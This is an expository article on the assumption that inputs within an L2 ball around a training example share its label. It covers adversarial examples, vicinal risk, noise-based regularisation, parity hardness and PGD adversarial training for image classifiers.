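# The L2 ball around a training example as a region of constant label

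## What it means for one example to stand for its neighbourhood

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting their internal numbers until their answers match the labels on many example pictures. The labels give the right answer only for the examples themselves. To get a classifier that also behaves well on slightly altered pictures, researchers commonly assume that every input within a chosen distance of a labelled example has the same label as the example. One labelled picture then stands for a whole region around it. The distance is commonly the straight-line (L2) distance between two lists of pixel values, which makes the region a ball.

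### Pictures as points

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels gives hw numbers, each a brightness between 0 and 1. A colour image gives 3hw numbers, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Two small datasets common in this field are MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and ship, and each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Every possible picture of a given size is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

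For each input x, the network computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Somewhere between the inputs it labels "cat" and those it labels "dog", the two scores are equal. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the decision boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs for which f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i is the score for label i. When i and j are the two highest-scoring labels, crossing this boundary changes the label the network returns.

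The L2 distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. For example, if two-pixel pictures have brightnesses (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, their squares add up to 0.25, and the distance is 0.5. The ball of radius ε around an example is the set of all inputs at distance at most ε from it. For two-pixel pictures the ball is a disc, and the same definition applies to pictures with 784 pixels. The main alternative, L∞ distance, is the largest difference in any single number, and its ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three.

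One large change to an image can have the same L2 distance as many small ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that switching a single greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off gives a distance of 1.0. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 1/28, or about nine of 255 brightness steps, gives the same distance. A person would see the first change as a speck and the second as a faint greying.

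### Two claims about one ball

The idea that an example stands for its ball combines two claims that need separate evidence. Here c(x) is the true label of x, meaning the label people would give it, even if x is a picture that appears in no dataset, and h(x) is the model's answer.

- The claim about the world: c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball around x. A region where this holds is label-consistent.
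- The claim about the model: h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in the ball around x.

Training can make a model give the same label everywhere in the ball, and a network that answers "cat" to every input does so at any radius. Training does not affect whether the true label is constant in the ball, which depends on how people see pictures and on the radius the researcher chose. If a small, deliberate change to an input alters the model's answer but not the label people would give, the changed input is an adversarial example. The opposite failure, in which the true label changes but the model's answer does not, is called excessive invariance.

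Much of the literature does not separate the two claims. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that researchers compare the model's answer h(x′) with its answer on the original example, h(x), with the original true label c(x), or with the new true label c(x′). The three comparisons agree if the model is right about x and the true label does not change nearby, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". They accept it for images that look alike to people but warn that it does not hold in general.

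*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the assumption of a constant label fails around every input. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and distance is the number of bits that differ. The true label c(x) is the parity of certain positions in x (whether the number of ones there is odd or even). Flipping any one of those bits switches the label, so every ball of radius 1 contains both labels. Under the rule that Gourdeau and colleagues call "constant in the ball", a classifier h is correct at x only if h(x′) equals c(x) for every x′ in the ball. A perfect classifier, which computes the parity correctly everywhere, therefore fails on every input. Under the "exact in the ball" rule, which compares h(x′) with c(x′) instead, it makes no errors.

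The constant-in-the-ball rule remains popular because it needs only the label of x, which the dataset supplies. Comparing the classifier's output on x′ with c(x′) is typically impossible, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. But the rule depends on the classes lying far enough apart, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes as a strong assumption about the data. That paper also considers the extreme case where the ball covers the whole input space, and the best classifier under the rule gives every input the same label.

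Benchmarks include the assumption of a constant true label in their definitions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, typically defines the allowed alterations as those that leave the true label unchanged. Robust accuracy is then the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. Because this scoring assumes that the true label is constant, a high score is evidence about the model but cannot be evidence for that assumption.

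### The test on handwritten digits

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", contains an early and explicit statement of the assumption in section 4. Researchers at the time credited deep networks with generalising to inputs far from any training example, such as the same object from another viewpoint. Szegedy and colleagues observed that this took for granted the more modest assumption that the model gives the correct class a high probability within a small enough radius of a training input. They wrote: "This kind of smoothness prior is typically valid for computer vision problems." A smoothness prior is an assumption, made before seeing data, that nearby inputs have the same or similar outputs.

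"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes the expectation that a model will assign high probability to the correct class for every input within a small enough radius of a training example. This is an expectation about the model, but the paper justifies it with a claim about images, that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally change their class. The paper doesn't specify the radius, so "small enough" means only that some radius works.

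To test the expectation, they searched for the nearest input that a network misclassifies. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 length that makes the network classify x + r as l, while keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to find when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and a loss that is low when the network scores l highly. They tuned the weight by repeated search.

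One of the MNIST networks trained by Szegedy and colleagues had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Its error rate was 0% on the training images and 1.64% on the test images. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to reduce its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Every training image, though supposed to stand for its neighbourhood, therefore had a close neighbour that the network misclassified. Random noise did far less damage. With Gaussian noise (an independent random amount added to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve), the network's error rate was 0% at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 5% at 0.3. In a high-dimensional space, such noise rarely points towards the nearest boundary.

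Other models failed at somewhat different distances. A linear classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights failed at 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of the undistorted test images. Images distorted to make the 100-unit network fail also produced 6.6% errors in a network with 200 units per layer, which made no errors under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

So the claim about the model failed, while the claim about the world held up, though on weaker evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye that the altered images were hard to tell from the originals, and their printed examples support this, but they did not ask a panel of people to label the images. Their search also returned individual points, and a 7 that still looks like a 7 at one point of the ball is little evidence about the other points at the same distance.

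### Per-pixel and total distance

The 0.058 is a root mean square: square the change in each pixel, average over the pixels, and take the root. L2 distance uses the sum in place of the average, so for an image of n numbers

L2 distance = √n × root-mean-square change per number.

For MNIST, √n is 28, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 55.4. The table converts some common figures. Its last column gives the root-mean-square change in brightness steps, out of 255.

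| Quantity | Numbers per image | Change per number | L2 distance | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, chosen distortion, MNIST | 784 | 0.058 | 1.6 | 14.8 |
| Szegedy and colleagues, Gaussian noise, MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 25.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner, mean distance found, MNIST | 784 | 0.049 | 1.36 | 12.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner, mean distance found, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
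| RobustBench, standard radius, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Radii on different datasets cannot be compared directly. If the change is spread evenly, a radius of 0.5 allows each number in the image to change by about 2.3 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and about 4.6 on MNIST.

The size of a distortion is easy to misstate. Szegedy and colleagues enlarge their distortions to 0.1 per pixel, but the formula they print divides by the L2 length. Taken literally, it would give a total distance of 0.1, which is 28 times too small. They also show digits made hardly readable by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. A set of reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, gives that 51% for noise of 0.1.

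### What a search can establish

Every distance in the table that comes from an attack is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If a search finds a misclassified input at distance 1.6, the nearest one is at 1.6 or closer. How much closer depends on the quality of the search. On the same MNIST network, the earlier DeepFool attack found misclassified inputs at a mean distance of 2.11, while Carlini and Wagner's attack found them at 1.36. On their CIFAR-10 network, the mean distances were 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

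One misclassified point in a given ball therefore refutes the claim about the model, but failing to find one does not prove it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole test sets by treating robust accuracy as a curve that gives, for each radius ε, the share of examples whose nearest misclassified input lies farther away than ε. Attacks overestimate that distance, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A lower bound on the true curve requires a certificate, which is a proof that the model's answer is constant within a stated radius of an input.

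Newer networks fail in the same way unless they are trained to resist attack. Paiton and colleagues searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and report that an ordinarily trained network fell from 95.25% accuracy to 51.43% at an L2 distance of 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25 and to 0% at 0.5. A second network was trained adversarially, meaning on the worst input that a search could find in the ball of radius 0.5 around each example. Its accuracy started lower, at 90.83%, but was still 65.4% at a distance of 0.5. Making a network larger does not help by itself. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), three versions of the vision model DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, all dropped below 1.6% on an image-retrieval score under attack.

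Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as isolated "pockets" that random sampling would almost never find. Paiton and colleagues dispute that they are isolated. Around each image, they looked for the direction with the closest boundary, then for the next closest at right angles to it, and so on. Even along the tenth direction, the ordinary network was only 10.48% accurate at a distance of 0.25, so the boundary was close in many directions.

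Szegedy and colleagues looked for the cause in how strongly a network can magnify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If it is L, moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L × r. For a network made of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole. They computed bounds for each of the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, and got values between 2.75 and 11. The product is roughly 790,000, so the bound allows a tiny change in the input to produce an enormous change in the output. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out. A further objection, from the reading-group slides, is that a Lipschitz constant describes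 the function over its whole domain, while the puzzle is about what happens close to particular images.

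## The smoothness prior behind the ball

The expectation that failed on Szegedy and colleagues' digits was a smoothness prior. Any method that learns from examples needs a prior, because labelled examples alone don't determine the label of any other input. For example, there are 2^784 possible pictures made of 784 black or white pixels, and a training set might label 60,000 of them. If there are two possible labels, then for any picture outside the training set, exactly half of the ways of labelling all the pictures that agree with the training set give it one label, and half give it the other. Labelling more pictures rules out some of these labellings, but the remaining ones are still evenly split on every unlabelled picture.

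A full record of the training process does not settle the matter either, as Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove with a construction. They start from any network with output f(w, x), where w stands for the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and x for the input. They pick an unseen input x* and define a second network:

f̃(w, x) = f(w, x) + ψ(x) φ(w)

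Here ψ is a bump over the input space that is zero and flat at every training input but nonzero at x*. The factor φ depends only on the weights, and its value differs between the start and end of training. Gradient-based training updates the weights using the outputs on the training inputs and the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Because ψ is zero at the training inputs, these outputs and derivatives are the same for both networks. The networks therefore have the same weights and training losses at every step, but their outputs at x* change by different amounts. A taller bump makes this difference larger, and a tall enough bump can change the label.

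The theorem shows that something other than the data has to exclude such bumps, though it is not evidence that ordinary networks contain them. Differentiability is not enough, since both networks are infinitely differentiable, but a limit on steepness helps. Suppose both networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and agree on a training example at distance r from x*. Each output can change by at most L × r between the example and x*, so the two outputs at x* differ by at most 2Lr. With L = 1, this bound is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 10 it is 20, which does not restrict outputs between 0 and 1.

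The assumption that nearby inputs share a label is the simplest prior because it needs only a distance, and L2 distance exists for any two lists of numbers of equal length, whatever they depict. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists ten general assumptions that help machines learn and calls smoothness the "most basic" of them. Others on the list are about how the world is organised, such as the assumption that concepts form a hierarchy. The paper's smoothness assumption, that nearby inputs generally have similar outputs, is weaker than the ball, which requires one identical label out to a fixed radius and assumes nothing beyond it.

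### A density in place of a point

Training a model means choosing a function f that makes some average loss small. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the output f(x) is from the label y, and a common choice is the squared difference. Ideally the average would run over all inputs the model will ever meet. Since nobody knows that distribution, ordinary training averages over the N examples:

R_emp(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

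This is the empirical risk. It amounts to assuming that inputs occur only at the exact positions of the examples, with a point mass of 1/N on each. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, develop a proposal by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik to spread each point mass over the example's vicinity. If pᵢ is a probability density around xᵢ, the vicinal risk is

R_vic(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) pᵢ(x) dx

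The integral uses the label yᵢ for every x, so the formula assumes that the true label is constant within the ball. Minimising it pushes the model towards predicting yᵢ throughout the ball.

Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, define the vicinity of an example as the ball of all points within a distance r of it, and one of the densities they consider is uniform on that ball. Another is the spherical Gaussian, which has no edge and whose weight decreases with distance at a rate set by the standard deviation σ. Engineers approximate the integral by adding fresh random noise to each example every time they train the model on it.

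How much the density matters depends on which functions f may be. If f can be any function at all, its value at each x can be chosen separately. With labels +1 and −1 and a loss that counts errors, the best answer at x is the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the L2 distance. Each example votes for its own label, with a weight that shrinks with distance. Statisticians call this the Parzen windows classifier. Suppose there is one example at 0 with label +1, one at 1 with label −1, and σ = 0.5. At x = 0.3 the votes are 0.84 for +1 and 0.38 for −1, so the answer is +1. As σ shrinks, the nearest example outweighs all the others, and the rule becomes "copy the label of the nearest example". With a larger σ, an example surrounded by examples of the other class can lose the vote at its own position. The vicinities then overlap with conflicting labels, and the formula settles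 the conflict by majority.

Now let f be linear, f(x) = w·x + b, with squared loss. Write the noise as ξ, with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, and no correlation between coordinates. Expanding the square gives

(w·(xᵢ + ξ) + b − yᵢ)² = (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + 2(w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

On average the middle term is zero, because the noise has mean zero. The average of (w·ξ)² is σ²‖w‖², because products of different coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to σ². So

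R_vic(f) = R_emp(f) + σ²‖w‖²

This is the objective of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. The equality is exact for every σ, and the noise need not be Gaussian. It also connects noise to smoothness, because ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant of a linear function. Moving the input a distance r in the direction of w changes the output by ‖w‖r, the largest change that any move of that length can produce.

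The penalty distinguishes between functions that fit the training data equally well. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equally bright in every training picture. Then x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 10x₁ − 9x₂ give identical outputs on all the training data, but their values of ‖w‖² are 1, 0.5 and 181. At σ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.01, 0.005 and 1.81, so training with noise favours the average and strongly disfavours the last function, whose output changes sharply when the pixels differ slightly.

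For linear classifiers with an error-counting loss, Chapelle and colleagues connect the risk under noise to the width of the ball. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move an example across it. A noisy copy lands on the wrong side about 16% of the time if the example is at distance σ from the boundary, 2.3% at 2σ, and 0.003% at 4σ. When σ is small, the examples nearest the boundary therefore account for almost all the risk. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, then as σ tends to zero the best boundary tends to that of the hard-margin support vector machine, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Equivalently, it maximizes the radius that balls around all the examples can share without the boundary cutting any of them. At σ = 0, every boundary that separates the examples has the same risk, so this preference disappears.

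Chapelle and colleagues tested linear classifiers on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case, averaging over 100 runs. With 10 training examples, the vicinal method with one fixed width had an error rate of 10.8%, against 11.3% for the hard-margin machine and 11.1% for a soft-margin version that tolerates some misclassified training examples. With 80 examples, the rates were 3.9%, 5.4% and 4.0%. The gain over the soft-margin machine is small, though widths that vary by example did somewhat better. An approximate vicinal method was also tested on telling ones from other digits in MNIST, with 1,000 training examples of each kind, and had an error rate of 2.08%, against 2.94% for the hard-margin machine. All these errors were measured on ordinary test inputs, so the results support the prior as an aid to generalisation but don't test robustness.

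The same framework can express the claim about the model without a label. For an unlabelled input u, Chapelle and colleagues add a term that compares f(x) at points x near u with f(u). The term is small whenever the model's output is constant near u, even if that output is wrong. In an artificial problem with 20 labelled and 100 unlabelled points, adding the term reduced the error from 5.0% to 4.3%.

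Vicinal risk is an average over points near the training examples, so a tiny region of wrong answers barely changes it. It can therefore be low even when every example has a misclassified point close to it, as with Szegedy and colleagues' digit network. Worst-case training replaces the average with the highest loss anywhere in the ball.

Researchers still use the vicinal principle. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes it as a way to make a function smooth around observed data, and applies it through mixup, which blends pairs of examples. A blend of 70% of one picture and 30% of another gets a label blended in the same proportions. Mixup therefore keeps the idea of training between the examples but does not hold the label constant.

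### Noise as a penalty on steepness

A linear function is equally steep everywhere, which is why the ridge result is exact. A neural network is steeper in some places than in others. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to such functions for small noise. Let t be the target for input x. Bishop approximates the output at the noisy input by

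f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f(x) + ½ ξᵀHξ

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes with each input number, and H holds the second derivatives. Squaring the error, averaging over the noise and dropping terms smaller than σ² gives

average of (f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (f(x) − t)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − t)Δf(x)

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f along each coordinate. (Bishop prints an extra factor of ½ before the last term, which does not affect the conclusion.) The gradient term penalises steepness, and for a linear function it is the σ²‖w‖² of ridge regression. The last term is awkward, because it can be negative without limit.

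Bishop's main result is that the last term is negligible at the minimum. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error returns the average target for each input. Small noise shifts this function by an amount of order σ². The average of f(x) − t is then also of order σ², and multiplying it by the σ² in front makes the whole term of order σ⁴. The argument holds even if individual targets scatter widely around their average. This leaves the ordinary error plus σ² times the average squared gradient, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

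The argument needs a model flexible enough to represent the average target and enough data to estimate it. The equivalence also concerns only the final minimum, which noise training and an explicit gradient penalty can reach by different routes (Leen, 1994, *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*). For a finite dataset, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, note that the last term also vanishes when the model fits every training target, because f(x) − t is then zero. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds recorded artefacts to brain signals during training, the result is a pure gradient penalty if either the model is locally linear in the directions of the noise or the gradient of the loss is close to zero. Because of the second condition, the approximation improves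 late in training.

The equivalence between adding noise and penalizing the gradient fails when the noise is large. Take f(x) = sin(kx) at an example with x = 0 and target 0. The gradient penalty is k²σ², while the exact average loss under Gaussian noise is ½(1 − exp(−2k²σ²)). For kσ = 0.1 the two agree closely, at 0.0100 and 0.0099. For kσ = 2 the penalty is 4 but the exact loss is only 0.50, because sin(kx) never differs from the target by more than 1. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports that adding noise to one input of an image-generation model during fine-tuning gave the same measured benefit over an eightfold range of noise levels, although the theoretical penalty grows with the square of the level.

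Leen gives a decomposition that holds for changes of any size. If x′ is an altered version of x with the same target t, then

(t − f(x′))² = (t − f(x))² + (f(x) − f(x′))² + 2(t − f(x))(f(x) − f(x′))

The first term on the right is the ordinary error. The next term, which contains no label, penalises the model for changing its output between x and x′. This is the claim about the model. The last term averages to zero if the model already returns the average target. The claim about the world is that the alteration leaves the target unchanged, which Leen assumes before doing any of this algebra. If the target does change for some x′, the formula still penalises the model for changing its output.

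Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, and with this loss the strength of the penalty varies with the model's confidence. For a two-class model with predicted probability p, Bishop derives a penalty of ½σ²‖∇p‖² / (p(1 − p)). If the model computes p by applying the logistic function to a score a, then ∇p = p(1 − p)∇a, and the penalty equals ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so small noise does little to flatten the score around examples that the model already classifies with confidence.

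A gradient penalty at the training examples also doesn't constrain the network over any fixed distance around them. Litman and Guo's bump is flat at every training input, so their two networks have the same input gradients there. Adding a gradient penalty at those points would leave their training histories identical and their answers at x* different. Noise of realistic size can do better because it samples points between the examples, but it helps only where those samples land. Constraints on the Lipschitz constant apply everywhere, but they can reduce accuracy. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) show that limiting every layer of a small network to a Lipschitz constant of 1 severely reduced its accuracy, while a gradient penalty near the data did not.

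### Objects that need not be balls

The vicinal formula doesn't require a vicinity to be round. *From Samples to Objects in Kernel Methods* (Pozdnoukhov and Samy Bengio, 2003) states the idea in a general form, turning each training sample into an "object", a set of points around the sample that all share its class. The object's shape comes from prior knowledge about which changes leave the class unchanged.

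If making a signal x louder or quieter does not change its class, the region of constant label is the line segment of scaled copies αx, with α between two limits. If each input number can shift independently up to its own limit without changing the class, the region is a box, which is the L∞ ball when the limits are equal. The L2 ball is the region to use when we know only that small changes in any direction do not change the class.

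Because of the object's shape, an input inside it can be farther from the original signal than an input outside it. Suppose the signal (2, 1) can be scaled by any factor from 0.5 to 2. Its object then includes (4, 2), at an L2 distance of 2.24, but not (1, 2), at a distance of 1.41. An L2 ball around (2, 1) large enough to contain (4, 2) would also contain (1, 2) and give it the same label, which the scaling argument does not support.

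Pozdnoukhov and Bengio build the objects into a kernel method, which scores the similarity of two inputs with a function called a kernel and classifies a new input by a weighted vote of training examples. A Gaussian kernel gives the score exp(−ρ²/2σ²), where ρ is normally the distance between the inputs. They replace ρ with the shortest distance to the object. For a ball of radius ε, that distance would be zero inside the ball and the distance to the centre minus ε outside it. A second version averages the kernel over a density spread along the object, as in vicinal risk, so the object can be "soft", with no sharp edge.

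Pozdnoukhov and Bengio tested both versions on brain recordings, where the task was to tell whether a person was imagining moving the left or the right hand. Each recording had 150 numbers, and the physics of the measurement suggested that its overall amplitude was irrelevant. With 413 training and 100 test recordings, both versions reduced the error from 9% to 6%, a difference of three recordings, and the two researchers reported only 79% confidence in the improvement. They also concede that objects are hard to write down for photographs, where the harmless changes include rotations in three dimensions under changing light. Researchers had already approximated such objects with tangent directions in the 1990s.

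### When there are too many variations

Whether the region is a ball or an object, a learner that relies on smoothness alone needs an example near each place where the answer changes. Bengio, Courville and Vincent argue that this is hopeless for tasks such as vision, because the number of ups and downs in the target function can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors behind the data. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) had earlier made this argument about kernel methods, and added that a function with many variations can still have a short description.

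Gourdeau and colleagues use the example of parity, which labels a string of bits "odd" or "even" by how many 1s it has among the bits that count. Suppose the strings have three bits, all of which count, and the learner is given every string except 111, which is "odd". Its three nearest neighbours, 110, 101 and 011, are all "even", so a vote among them gives the wrong label. The same happens whichever string is missing, because changing one bit always changes the label.

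The number of examples needed then grows with the number of strings. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, considers kernel methods that must learn every parity function on d bits, whichever subset of the bits determines the label. With labels of +1 and −1, guaranteeing a mean squared error of at most 0.1 requires at least 0.9 × 2^d examples. For 20 bits, that is about 944,000 of the 1,048,576 possible strings.

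Yet if the labels contain no errors, the 20 strings that contain a single 1 are enough to identify the function. Each is labeled "odd" exactly when the position of its 1 counts, so the 20 labels reveal the whole rule. Hsu's bound applies even to kernel methods that may choose their strings in advance, so these 20 examples would not be enough for them. The difficulty lies in predicting from similarity to examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends the hardness of parity to every kernel that is unaffected by rotating the input space, including the kernel that describes very wide, fully connected neural networks.

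Unlike the output of a parity function, the label of a photograph stays the same under most single-pixel changes. But in high dimensions, a learner that assumes only smoothness still needs a huge number of examples. If the target is known only to have a bounded Lipschitz constant, the best achievable squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(2+d)) for N examples in d dimensions, a standard rate that Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) restate in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 10^((2+d)/2) times as many examples, which is a factor of 100 in two dimensions, a million in ten, and 10^393 in the 784 dimensions of MNIST.

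Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space. Banerjee and Sarkar show that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension can replace d in the rate. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) finds that stability under small deformations is not a much stronger assumption than a bounded Lipschitz constant, and does not by itself avoid the exponential growth. Litman and Guo bound how much of a network's change on unseen inputs cannot be predicted from its change on the training inputs, but their bound is useful only when the network has far more well-behaved derivatives than the data have dimensions.

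This is all consistent with the claim that a sufficiently small ball around a photograph has one true label, but it refutes the idea that such balls alone are enough to label new photographs. If the radius is small enough to keep the label constant, the ball may fall far short of the next photograph of the same thing. Enlarging the ball to reach that photograph may bring in other classes. The assumption can therefore be a sound requirement for robustness but contribute little to generalisation.

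Bengio, Courville and Vincent answer their own objection by proposing that the learner first find a better representation, meaning a new list of numbers computed from the input, and apply smoothness there. Methods such as nearest neighbours need on the order of N examples or parameters to distinguish N regions of the input space, because each region has its own parameters. Features that can be on or off independently require fewer, because every region reuses the same features. Ten such features distinguish up to 1,024 combinations, and a learner can find out what "wears glasses" looks like without seeing glasses in each of the 512 combinations of the other nine.

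For parity, a suitable representation is a single number recording whether the relevant bits contain an odd number of ones. All "odd" strings then sit at one point and all "even" strings at another, so a vote of neighbours is always right. But building that representation requires already knowing the rule. Bengio and colleagues accept the general point, and observe that learning a representation and then using a kernel on it is equivalent to learning the similarity function. The ball can still be used, but its distance now comes from the data, and whether the label is constant inside it now depends on what the representation keeps. If the representation discards a difference that people use to tell two classes apart, inputs from both classes can fall at the same point, and no radius separates them.

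## Training and certifying a constant answer inside the ball

Most work on robustness keeps the pixel ball and changes the model so that it gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. Adversarial training tries to achieve this by training on the worst point it can find in each ball, and a certificate proves that the answer is constant.

### The robust objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal of adversarial training in one formula:

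min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, and δ is a change to the input x with L2 length ‖δ‖. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst point of the ball. The outer minimum is a search for weights that keep this loss low on average. Mądry and colleagues allow any set of changes in place of the L2 ball and use the L∞ ball in their experiments.

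The formula keeps the label y fixed as δ varies, so, like vicinal risk, it assumes that the true label is constant throughout the ball. Training then aims to make the model answer y at every point in the ball. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, the model does so for that example's ball.

### Projected gradient ascent

No formula gives the inner maximum when f is a neural network, so engineers approximate it with a search. Most papers call the search projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it descends on the negative of the loss. For an L2 ball of radius ε and a step length α, PGD works as follows.

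1. Start from a random change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. This is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Divide g by its own L2 length and take a step: δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖.
4. If ‖δ‖ is now greater than ε, shrink δ back to the surface of the ball: δ ← ε δ/‖δ‖.
5. If any pixel of x + δ has left the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest limit. This brings the pixel closer to its original value, so the point stays in the ball.
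6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose ε = 0.5, α = 0.2 and the current change to two pixels is (0.3, 0.3). If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the step is 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16). Adding this to the current change gives (0.42, 0.46), which has length 0.62 and is outside the ball. Multiplying it by 0.5/0.62 gives about (0.34, 0.37), which is on the surface.

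Normalising the gradient gives every step the same length. Without it, the search would barely move near examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero there. The L∞ version, which Mądry and colleagues use, takes only the sign of each gradient entry and then limits each entry of δ separately. Lecture slides from Tulane University describe the same method of stepping and projecting, with normalisation as the projection for other balls.

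Adversarial training searches the ball around each example in a batch for the point with the highest loss, then makes an ordinary weight update using the points it finds and the original labels. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst point gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Its conditions do not hold exactly here, because neural networks have kinks and the search finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss they measured fall steadily in their experiments.

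Mądry and colleagues also examined how good the approximate maxima are by starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The end points were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but their losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

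The strength of the search still affects the result. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their adversarially trained network was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% accurate against 20 runs of 100 steps. Training with a one-step search can be useless at large radii. The network learned to resist the changes that this search produces, but had no robustness to the longer search. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes the general limitation. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point the search finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it provides no guarantee, which would require an upper bound.

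### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and the Lipschitz constant of the score is ‖w‖, so the lowest margin in the ball is

m − ε‖w‖

The change that lowers the margin most is δ = −εy w/‖w‖, a move of length ε straight towards the boundary. For example, suppose w = (3, 4), b = −2.4, x = (0.6, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin m is 1.8 + 1.6 − 2.4 = 1, and ‖w‖ is 5. With ε = 0.1, the worst change is (−0.06, −0.08), and the margin falls to 0.5. With ε = 0.2, it falls to zero, because the boundary is at distance m/‖w‖ = 0.2 from x.

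If the loss is a decreasing function of the margin, robust training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with ε‖w‖ subtracted from every margin. Noise has a related effect in ridge regression, where it adds σ²‖w‖² to the squared loss. The robust penalty is instead applied inside the loss, so it changes almost nothing for an example whose margin is already so large that the loss is flat.

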